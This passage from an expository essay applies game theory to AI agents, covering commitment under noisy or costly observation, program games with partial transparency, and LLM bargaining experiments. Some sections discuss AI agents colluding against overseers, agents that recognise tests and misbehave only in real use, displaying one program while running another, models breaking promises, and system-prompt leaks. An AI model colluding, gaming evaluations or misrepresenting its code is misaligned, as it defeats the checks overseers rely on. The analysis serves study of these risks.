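| Partner plays Up | 4, 4 | 6, 3 |
| Partner plays Down | 3, 1 | 5, 2 |

In simultaneous play, the partner plays Up, the agent plays Left and each gets 4. If the partner moves first and the agent sees the move, the partner plays Down and gets 5, while the agent plays Right and gets 2.

Now suppose the agent sees the wrong action 1% of the time. In a pure-strategy equilibrium where the partner plays Down, the agent already knows the partner will play Down, so if it sees Up, it concludes that the signal is wrong and still plays Right. But if the agent always plays Right, the partner gets 6 from Up and only 5 from Down, so it would switch to Up. No such equilibrium therefore exists. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, the partner plays Up and the agent plays Left whatever it sees, as in simultaneous play.

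The argument still holds if the signal is wrong only one time in a million. Bagwell proved that, with any such noise, the pure-equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the simultaneous game, provided the follower has a single best reply to each action.

In the yield-or-insist game, the partner's favourite outcome, where it insists and the agent yields, survives noise because it is already an equilibrium of simultaneous play. Noise also brings back the opposite outcome, which a perfectly visible commitment rules out. In that outcome, the partner yields, the agent insists whatever it sees, and the agent gets 4.

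### An equilibrium close to the leader's outcome

In reply, van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. When the signal is 99% accurate, Bagwell's game has three equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Partner plays Down | Agent plays Right after seeing Down | Agent plays Right after seeing Up | Partner's payoff | Agent's payoff |
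|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Never | Never | Never | 4 | 4 |
| Low commitment | 1% | 51% | Never | 4.01 | 3.97 |
| High commitment | 99% | Always | 49% | 4.99 | 2.01 |

In the high-commitment equilibrium, the partner occasionally plays Up, so the agent can no longer dismiss an Up signal as an error. An Up signal is equally likely to come from a real Up or a misread Down, so the agent is indifferent between its replies. It plays Right about half the time after seeing Up and every time after seeing Down. If the partner switches from Down to Up, it gains 1 directly but loses 1 on average because the agent plays Right less often.

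Turocy found that this equilibrium exists as long as the signal is at least 75% accurate. The agent's payoff is then 2 plus the error rate, so noise barely helps the agent. It gets 2.1 at 90% accuracy and 2.25 at 75%. If accuracy is between 25% and 75%, only the simultaneous outcome remains, and the agent gets 4.

*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the reply to games with several leaders and followers. Unless the payoffs contain special coincidences, at least one outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome with slight noise. However, *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) showed that mixed equilibria under noise don't come close to the outcome with perfect observation if the leader must first buy an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price.

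Theory alone doesn't settle which of several equilibria players will reach. Van Damme and Hurkens's selection theory favours the high-commitment equilibrium, but Oechssler and Schlag (2000) found that almost all the evolutionary and learning processes they considered led to the simultaneous outcome.

### A laboratory test

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on students in Berlin, who played for money in a game with the same incentives. Each leader wrote a choice on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew a numbered chip that determined whether the signal on the outside was correct. Leaders met a new follower each round.

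| Wrong signals | Leaders who committed, first round | Leaders who committed, last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts that nobody commits when there is noise. With 10% noise, few leaders committed at first, but most did once they had some experience. Huck and Müller suspect that leaders in the game without noise sometimes switched out of boredom.

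Commitment worked because followers treated the signal as if it were the action, and leaders learned to rely on this. In the noisy games, followers ignored a signal of commitment in only 16 of 212 cases, about as rarely as followers ignored a commitment in the game without noise. A follower who went along with a commitment earned only 2.40 marks a round, compared with 4.80 in the simultaneous outcome. The leaders' final choices were consistent with the high-commitment equilibrium, but too few followers saw the opposite signal to test their response to it well.

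### Paying to look

Observation can also be accurate but costly. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies contests such as lobbying, where a second player can pay to see how much effort the first has made. A second player who is already certain of that effort learns nothing by looking, so they won't pay even a tiny fee. The first player knows this, so they choose the same effort as in simultaneous play.

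In these contests, the first player can't make looking worthwhile by randomizing its effort, because a single level of effort is always the most profitable. Every equilibrium therefore gives the players the same payoffs as simultaneous play. In *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), Morgan and Várdy extended the result to standard models of firms that compete on quantity or price. In the earlier example with two firms, the leader gained by producing more because its rival saw this and cut back. If the rival must pay any fee to look, both firms produce and earn the same as in simultaneous play.

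When players have only a few actions, the advantage of committing first can survive if they randomize, as Várdy showed in 2004. Suppose the agent in Bagwell's game can pay 0.01 to see the partner's action. In one equilibrium, the partner plays Down 99% of the time, and the agent looks half the time and otherwise plays Right. The partner gets 5 and the agent gets 2.01. Doubling the fee doubles how often the partner plays Up but doesn't change how often the agent looks. The same pattern appeared when the partner paid to simulate the agent.

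Morgan and Várdy proved that commitment also keeps its full value in tournaments where the second player sees a result that depends partly on luck, provided the fee for seeing it is small enough. A long jumper, for example, may know how hard a rival tried and still want to know how far the rival jumped.

### How much doubt is enough

The arguments against commitment assume that the agent has no doubt about what its partner will do. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) argues that this is rarely true outside a model, because a partner may be irrational or have unexpected preferences or beliefs. An agent with some doubt has a reason to observe its partner and act on what it sees, which gives the partner a reason to commit.

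In Bagwell's game, the agent prefers Left if it thinks Up is more likely than Down, and Right otherwise. Suppose it expects Down with 98% probability and then sees Up through a signal that is 99% accurate. It now thinks Up is about 67% likely, so it plays Left. If it had expected Down with 99.5% probability, the same signal would raise the probability of Up only to 33%, and it would still play Right. A signal therefore changes the agent's reply only if the signal's error rate is lower than the probability the agent had given to the action it now sees. The same rule applies in the yield-or-insist game, because the agent's best reply there also changes at the point where the partner's two actions are equally likely.

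An observation that sometimes fails to arrive but is never wrong can be much more powerful than a noisy one. Suppose the agent in the yield-or-insist game sees the partner's action with probability s and otherwise sees nothing. If the partner expects the agent to insist unless it sees the partner insist, yielding gets the partner 1. Insisting gets it 4 when the agent sees this and yields, and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4s. If s is above one quarter, the partner therefore does better to insist, so the only equilibrium is the one in which it gets 4. A signal that always arrives and is right 99% of the time can't guarantee the partner this outcome, because an agent that is certain its partner will yield can dismiss a contrary signal as an error.

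How often the follower must see the leader's choice depends on the game. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's example, two firms choose how much to produce. If the follower sees the leader's choice at least 75% of the time, the leader gets the full benefit of going first. If the follower sees it less than two-thirds of the time, both firms play as if they were choosing simultaneously. Between those thresholds, the leader randomizes how much it produces.

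### Knowing part of a program

A player may also see some aspects of another player's behavior clearly and others not at all. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) raises this problem for security patrols, where an attacker may be able to observe only some aspects of the defender's actions. Similarly, someone may be able to query an AI model without seeing its weights, or may know only which company made it.

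In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux and colleagues model such partial knowledge by giving each program a belief about the other program instead of its code. A transparency map τ determines this belief. For each program q that the partner might submit, τ(q) is a list of programs that the partner might be running, with a probability for each. If the agent submits p, its payoff is

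u(p(τ(q)), q(τ(p)))

where p(τ(q)) is the action p takes after receiving the belief τ(q). With full transparency, τ(q) gives probability 1 to q itself, as in an ordinary program game. With no transparency, τ gives the same belief whatever the partner submits, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original game.

A program then needs a rule for acting on a belief. Under the rule that Duclaux and colleagues use, the program works out what it would do against each candidate and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least α, its caution threshold. For example, DupocBot defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Suppose a version of it with a caution threshold of 0.8 assigns probability 0.5 to its partner being DupocBot, 0.35 to CooperateBot and 0.15 to DefectBot. It proves that DupocBot and CooperateBot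 would cooperate with it. Their probabilities add up to 0.85, so it cooperates.

If the partner is DefectBot, the agent has now cooperated with a defector, which DupocBot never does under full transparency. The proofs are still correct, but they are about programs that the partner isn't running. They also show only what each candidate would do if it knew exactly whom it faced, but the real partner also acts on a belief. An agent can therefore lose its protection without any error in its reasoning. Raising its caution to 1 would prevent the mistake in this example, but the agent would then also refuse to cooperate with a real DupocBot whenever it thought there was any chance of facing DefectBot.

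### Undetectable deviations

Partial knowledge is useless for sustaining cooperation if it leaves out whatever determines the other side's action. Duclaux and colleagues say a player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that takes any action it likes and looks the same to the other side. They proved that if both players can do this, the pure equilibria of the program game have the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

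To see why, suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but the partner's action is not a best response to the agent's. The partner could then switch to a lookalike program that plays a best response. The agent's program would receive the same belief as before, so it would take the same action. The partner would gain from the switch, so the programs weren't in equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to the agent, so each player's action must be a best response to the other's.

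In the yield-or-insist game, this rules out mutual yielding, which programs that read each other's code can sustain. Mutual yielding fails even if only one side can deviate undetected, because that side would switch to insisting and get 4 instead of 3. A partner could read 99% of an agent's code and still be unable to rely on the agent to yield if the other 1% determines whether it does.

### A sudden jump in cooperation

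Duclaux and colleagues then varied transparency in the Prisoner's Dilemma, using belief-based versions of the eight programs described earlier and the same payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. A program's belief gives more weight to candidates that resemble its actual opponent. In some tests, resemblance meant taking the same actions against the same opponents, and in others it meant having similar code.

They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removes:

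t = 1 − (remaining uncertainty) / (initial uncertainty)

With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits, meaning it takes three yes-or-no questions to identify the program. At a transparency of 0.48, about 1.56 bits remain, roughly the uncertainty among three equally likely programs.

With signals based on behaviour and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium too, and every simulated population reaches it. Signals become more informative gradually, but each program switches from defection to cooperation at a fixed threshold, so a small change in belief can reverse its action. More cautious programs need more transparency before full cooperation is possible:

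| Caution | Transparency needed, signals based on behaviour | Transparency needed, signals based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Less cautious programs need less transparency to cooperate when signals are based on code, while more cautious ones need less when signals are based on behaviour. Predicting whether programs will cooperate therefore requires knowing which programs the signal makes hard to tell apart, as well as how much information it provides.

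Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency. Below the threshold, populations nearly always end up there, though in a few narrow ranges they cycle without settling. The single threshold depends on the open question about proof lengths mentioned earlier. If that question has the opposite answer, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but more cautious programs can also fully cooperate at some low levels and not at the levels in between.

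Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI agents that are supposed to check on one another. If such agents cooperate, they could be colluding against the people who rely on them, so a designer might want to keep transparency below the threshold.

### Tests that the agent can recognise

Someone who can't read an agent's code may be able to test the agent by giving it inputs and recording what it does. Duclaux and colleagues point out that the agent can then change its behaviour on every other input without being detected. Testing can therefore deter bad behaviour only if the agent can't tell test inputs from those in real use.

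Suppose an agent defects on a random 1% of inputs, whether or not they are tests. A hundred tests have a 63% chance of catching it. If the agent can recognise tests and defects only in real use, no number of tests will catch it. A partner who relies on the results then knows no more about how the agent will act than one who has observed nothing.

Duclaux and colleagues connect this problem to AI models that are aware of being evaluated. Suspicion alone isn't enough to defeat a test, because a model that suspected a test everywhere couldn't behave differently when it mattered. More broadly, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor appear to be weakening in its pre-release tests.

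### False or swapped code

Program games also assume that the code a player reads is the code that will run. A player who can show one program and run another can deviate without being detected, because the displayed code stays the same whatever the hidden program does. If both players can do this, the theorem applies and the pure equilibrium outcomes are again those of simultaneous play.

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, a partner could display FairBot's code but run a program that always defects. An agent running FairBot finds a valid proof that the displayed program will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets 0. FairBot's guarantee of at least 1 holds only if the partner runs the code it displays.

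An occasional check can deter this. Suppose the agent has probability v of discovering a swap before it acts, and defects if it does. The partner gets 4 if the swap succeeds and 1 if the agent discovers it, for an average of 4 − 3v. It gets 3 from running the displayed code, so swapping leaves it worse off if v is above one third. The same probability is enough in the yield-or-insist game, where a partner can display a program that yields only to its exact copy and run one that insists. If the agent discovers this and insists, the partner gets at most 1. The check must come after the partner's last chance to change its program, since otherwise the partner can pass the check and then swap.

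An agent has no reason to give up any payoff to check a partner it fully trusts, just as a follower has no reason to give up any to see a move it already expects. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma only the partner can swap its code, and the agent can run a check that always reveals a swap but lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05. In one equilibrium, the partner swaps its code 5% of the time and the agent checks one time in three. The partner's average payoff is 3 and the agent's is 2.85.

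## Which benchmark fits an AI agent that can be inspected, simulated or queried?

How well a partner can predict an AI agent depends on the partner's access to it. Someone who meets an unfamiliar shopping bot once knows almost nothing about its policy. Someone who has downloaded the bot's weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, can run a copy as often as they like. Five common kinds of access correspond to the benchmarks as follows:

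| Access | Benchmark | What the partner learns | What stays hidden | Who can still change policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown agent, met once | Simultaneous | At most, what similar agents tend to do | The policy and the action | Both, but neither can respond to the other |
| Public weights and a known system prompt | Agent leads | The chance of each action in any situation the partner can recreate | Random draws, private context, later updates | The partner |
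| Unlimited queries to a hosted model | Agent leads, estimated from samples | Estimates of those chances | The same, plus rare behaviour that no query triggered | The partner |
| Partner posts a final offer or deploys a fixed bot first | Partner leads | Nothing new, unless it has also studied the agent | The agent's policy and private context | The agent |
| Attested code on both sides | Program | The agent's whole program | Random draws and private data | Neither |

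A system prompt contains the instructions that a business gives a model before a conversation starts. Attested code is code that secure hardware or a trusted third party certifies as the code actually running.

A partner who has an agent's weights but not its prompt knows only part of its policy. A business might run a public model with a secret instruction never to pay more than $50, and the partner would still have to guess the limit. A leaked prompt can reveal more, because the partner can often run the same model with it. People have repeatedly got chatbots to reveal their system prompts, though a chatbot may omit or invent parts.

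*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) matches terms from game theory with terms from machine learning, and it pairs "credible commitment" with "frozen weights". A deployed model's weights stay frozen during a conversation, but its owner can edit the prompt or switch to a newer model the next day. The agent-leads benchmark therefore applies only if the policy stays the same from when the partner studies it until the agent acts.

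A language model with frozen weights can also have a responsive policy, because it reads its partner's messages. If a partner has studied such an agent and can make a commitment that the agent will see, the partner can test each possible commitment on a copy and choose the one that gives the partner the best outcome. So a tester has to ask separately what the partner knows and whether it can commit.

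A partner who knows only an agent's developer may have little idea how it plays. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026), ten open-weight models played one another in five games, including Chicken, with 300 single rounds per pairing. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 drove straight in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions always swerved. The two that always swerved had the highest average scores of the ten models, and the 8-billion version had the lowest. But the models had no information about which opponent they faced. A partner who knew the 8-billion version's policy would swerve, and that version would then do well.

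### Learning a policy from queries

In the yield-or-insist game, a partner who can query the agent only needs to learn whether it yields more than half the time. If the agent yields 60% of the time, 100 queries give the right answer about 97% of the time, provided the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real play. If it yields 51% of the time, 100 queries give the wrong answer about 38% of the time. Acting on this sampling error lowers the partner's payoff by only 0.02, because its two replies are almost equally good, but raises the agent's payoff from 0.51 to 3.49.

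Predicting most agents requires estimating far more than one probability. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can reconstruct a hidden program from its behaviour. The targets were 75 programs that language models had written for five games, including poker. In each of five rounds, the model being tested watched the target play 20 opponents and could write up to five opponents of its own to provoke revealing moves. It then wrote a program to imitate the target.

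The best of the twelve models closed 72% of the gap between a simple starter program's behaviour and the target's, and the weakest closed 34%. One open-weight model closed about half the gap for an average of six cents per target. Targets that played better were no harder to reconstruct. Writing opponents to probe the target helped strong models a little and made almost no difference to weaker ones, so most of the information came from watching the target play.

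Rahmani and colleagues then gave each model its own reconstructions and asked it to write programs to beat the targets. The reconstructions made these programs more successful, especially those by weaker models. A partner can thus gain from an imperfect copy of a policy it has never read. But the targets were ordinary programs of at most about 450 lines, and a language model's policy may be much harder to reconstruct.

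A partner can also infer an agent's preferences. In *Learning a Stackelberg Leader's Incentives from Optimal Commitments*, Chen, Deng and colleagues study a platform that chooses its best commitment for each type of user. An outsider opens many accounts, gives each different preferences, and records how the platform treats it. The outsider can then construct a payoff function that ranks almost all outcomes as the platform does. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that the number of accounts needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

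The outsider can then mislead the platform by misrepresenting its own payoffs, as in the earlier example, without knowing the platform's payoffs beforehand. According to a 2021 result by Birmpas and colleagues, such a follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its security value. The method relies on the agent making exactly optimal commitments and treating every account as a new user. Limiting queries or checking for accounts with the same owner would therefore make it harder to use.

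### Does knowing more help a bargainer?

Several recent experiments gave one bargaining agent extra information about the other. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) varied which side knew the other's limit (the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would accept). Both sides named a price at the same time in each of up to six rounds, and they traded at the midpoint if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Each of five models played against itself, with 80 negotiations per condition.

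The informed side did worse with all five models, although standard bargaining theory predicts that it will do better. The buyer took between 58% and 70% of the available gains when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller took between 62% and 68% when only the buyer knew them.

The uninformed side opened with a price beyond the other's true limit in about two-thirds of negotiations, compared with 5–7% when both sides knew both limits. The informed side opened more softly and conceded more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the uninformed side's ignorance to a commitment to a tough position, but the two are alike only in their effect, since the uninformed agents could back down and did make concessions.

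Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, used a car sale with ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. They told one side, both or neither which terms the other cared about most, and ran 100 negotiations for each case. On their scale, 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is the best possible deal:

| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | No deal |
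|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer gained and the seller lost. The models' written reasoning showed that they understood the information, but sellers used it to offer buyers what they wanted without getting much in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

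Results from live competition are similar. In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without access to a structured description of the opponent's behaviour so far. The description raised average scores by 2.5 percentile points in bargaining, 1.9 in negotiation and 5.9 in persuasion, but all three differences could have been due to chance.

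These experiments varied what one side knew about the other's limits, priorities or past behaviour, which is less than the agent-leads benchmark assumes. None compared play with and without access to the other side's system prompt or weights. They do show that a partner can have useful information and fail to benefit from it. The theory assumes that an informed partner plays a best response, which untrained language models often don't find.

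### First offers, promises and final offers

Making the first proposal differs from committing first. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The experiment varied who proposed first and how patient each side was, meaning how little of a deal's value it lost with each extra round. Each agent knew both sides' patience. Patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides split the value. Who proposed first, the models' capability and the buyer's type together accounted for the other 10%.

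Either side could reject a proposal and make a counteroffer, so proposing first gave little power. The stated patience worked more like a commitment, because the researchers fixed it in advance and told both sides. Liang and Xu point out that a business can choose how patient its agent is, regardless of how much delay hurts the business. But in practice the other side would need a reason to believe the stated figure.

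Speed can still matter when agents don't compare offers. In some conditions of the simulated market in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first proposal they received. GPT-4.1, in one of its better results, took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. A seller facing such agents can win by answering quickly, without committing to anything.

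A final offer fits the partner-leads benchmark better. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) gave twelve models a fixed schedule of take-it-or-leave-it offers. A best-responding agent accepts any offer that gives it more than rejecting would. Only one model set its acceptance threshold at the payoff from rejecting. Another accepted every offer, even taking 10 points when rejecting guaranteed 40, in all 540 games with that choice. Two others rejected nearly every offer in a version where accepting always earned more. A partner who leads can take almost everything from the model that accepts every offer. It can take almost nothing from the two that refuse, though they also earn almost nothing.

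An announcement that the partner can take back does not fit the benchmark. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), researchers assigned models public announcements in six one-shot games, then let them choose their actions privately. Frontier models easily broke these promises when it served their interests. Researchers can use the scenarios in *GT-HarmBench* (2026) to test whether an agent treats promises and commitments differently. In one set, the other party states its intentions in a message, while in another it has signed a binding contract with independent monitoring and large penalties.

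### Partners trained to bargain

A partner that trains against the agent gains much more than one that merely has information about it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer against a seller whose policy stayed fixed. The buyer's reward for a deal was

reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

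and it got 0 if there was no deal. After training on 802 products, its average reward on 128 new ones rose from 0.01 to 0.77. On the deals it closed, its share of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost rose from 24% to 84%, so the seller's share fell from 76% to 16%. In one negotiation, the trained buyer had a budget of $56, opened at $10 and paid $30.

When Liu and colleagues prompted the seller to be stubborn and refuse nearly all offers, the trained buyer's reward fell sharply, to 0.12. The buyer had not trained against this seller, so a buyer that had might get more.

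The buyer also earned 0.41 against a GPT-5.4 seller that it had not faced in training. Its reward was lower than against the seller it trained with because the new seller was tougher. An untrained GPT-5.4 buyer's reward fell by a similar proportion between the same two sellers, from 0.40 to 0.18. Most of the trained buyer's advantage therefore carried over to the new seller.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained buyers and sellers, each against a fixed opponent. A trained buyer who knew the seller's limit lowered the average price by about 45% of the available gains. Without that knowledge, it lowered the price by only 12% to 21% of the gains, but it had trained with the knowledge and may have come to depend on it. In one case, a trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have done better by walking away.

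### A procedure for measuring exploitability

These experiments suggest a procedure with four steps:

1. Write down the access. List what each side can see of the other (weights, prompt, number of queries, past play), who can commit, and when each owner can last change its policy.
2. Freeze the agent, then train or search for partners that use only this access. Reward them for their own payoff, and record how much training they needed.
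3. Test partners that commit before the agent acts as well as partners that don't. Let the agent see each commitment, and record its reply.
4. Report both sides' payoffs, next to what each gets when neither has any access to the other.

For the third step, a tester can give the agent a range of final offers, from generous to stingy. The reply to each offer matters more than the average rejection rate, because an agent that rejects offers at random can have the same rate as one that rejects only the bad ones, but a committing partner can exploit them very differently.

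The averages in the fourth step should include failed negotiations. In a second experiment, Cosentino and colleagues made informed agents state what they would give up and what they wanted in return before each offer. Sellers' average on closed deals rose from 0.440 to 0.463, but the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%. If each failure counts as 0, the sellers' average fell from 0.383 to 0.370.

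Tests against an opponent also need many repetitions. Mammadli and colleagues found that they could tell models apart better as they added runs, up to about 150 per pairing. About five repeats are often enough to stabilise results on ordinary question-answering tests, which have no opponent to add noise.

### Four agents and four partners

In the yield-or-insist game, the procedure needs no training because the best replies are easy to calculate. Of the agents below, one always yields and another always insists. The best-responder yields if it learns that its partner will insist, and otherwise insists. The conditional yielder yields if it can prove that its partner will yield to it, and otherwise insists.

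Each partner comes with its own access. The half-and-half mixer and the agent know nothing about each other. The informed replier knows the agent's policy, but the agent sees nothing of the partner. The committed insister makes a commitment that the agent sees. A copy and the agent can read each other's code. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first:

| Agent | Half-and-half mixer | Informed replier | Committed insister | Copy |
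|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 2, 3.5 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Always insists | 2, 0.5 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Best-responder | 2, 0.5 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Conditional yielder | 2, 0.5 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

All four agents get 2 against the mixer, as any policy would. Against the informed replier, the agent that always yields comes last and the other three tie for first. Against the committed insister, the agent that always yields ties for first with the best-responder. Against copies, the agent that always yields ties with the conditional yielder, and the best-responder gets 0.

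The best-responder clashes with its copy because neither can prove that the other will insist. The best-responding program described earlier yields when it can't prove anything, and it gets 3 against its copy but only 1 against an informed replier. Two agents that both "best-respond" can therefore score very differently, so a tester has to specify what an agent does when it learns nothing.

With attested code, the conditional yielder can rely on its proofs. If the attestation covers the model but not its prompt, each side has only partial knowledge of the other. The simulations in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* suggest that cooperation may then fail completely until transparency reaches a threshold.

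### The strongest partner or the likeliest one

Security testers usually assume a capable attacker, and people testing AI agents have good reasons to do the same. Prompts leak, companies release weights, and anyone can query a public service. A trick that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on thousands. Reconstructing a simple policy can cost only a few cents. A partner can also learn to take most of the gains from a fixed opponent, as the trained buyers and sellers show.

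This assumption is also safe in zero-sum games, but not in the yield-or-insist game, where the strongest partner knows the agent's policy and can also commit first. Against this partner, the agent that always insists gets 4, the conditional yielder gets 3, and the other two get 1. A tester who tested only against this partner would choose the agent that always insists, which gets 0 against both a committed insister and a copy of itself.

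Designers who assume the strongest possible partner may give up useful deals to prevent losses that few partners would cause. In the bargaining experiments, for example, the untrained models had information they could have exploited, but they often did worse with it than without it.

These results support testing an agent against the partners it is likely to meet, with the access they are likely to have, because such a test predicts how the agent will do when its owner first deploys it. If 90% of partners yield or insist with equal probability and 10% are committed to insisting, the agent that always yields and the best-responder each average 1.9, while the other two agents average 1.8.

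The trouble is that partners can respond to the choice of agent. Suppose the mixers learn the agent's policy and become able to commit, while the committed insisters stay as they are:

| Agent | Average payoff at first | Average payoff after the mixers learn its policy | A mixer's gain per game from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Always insists | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
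| Best-responder | 1.9 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Conditional yielder | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

The two agents that did best at first now do worst. Partners also have more reason to study some agents than others. If learning the policy and setting up a commitment lowers a partner's payoff by 35 units, the partner makes up the loss after 10 games against the best-responder, 14 against the conditional yielder and 70 against either of the other two. A tester who assumes the most likely level of access should therefore also estimate how much partners would gain from better access, because partners are likely to study an agent closely if they benefit from doing so.
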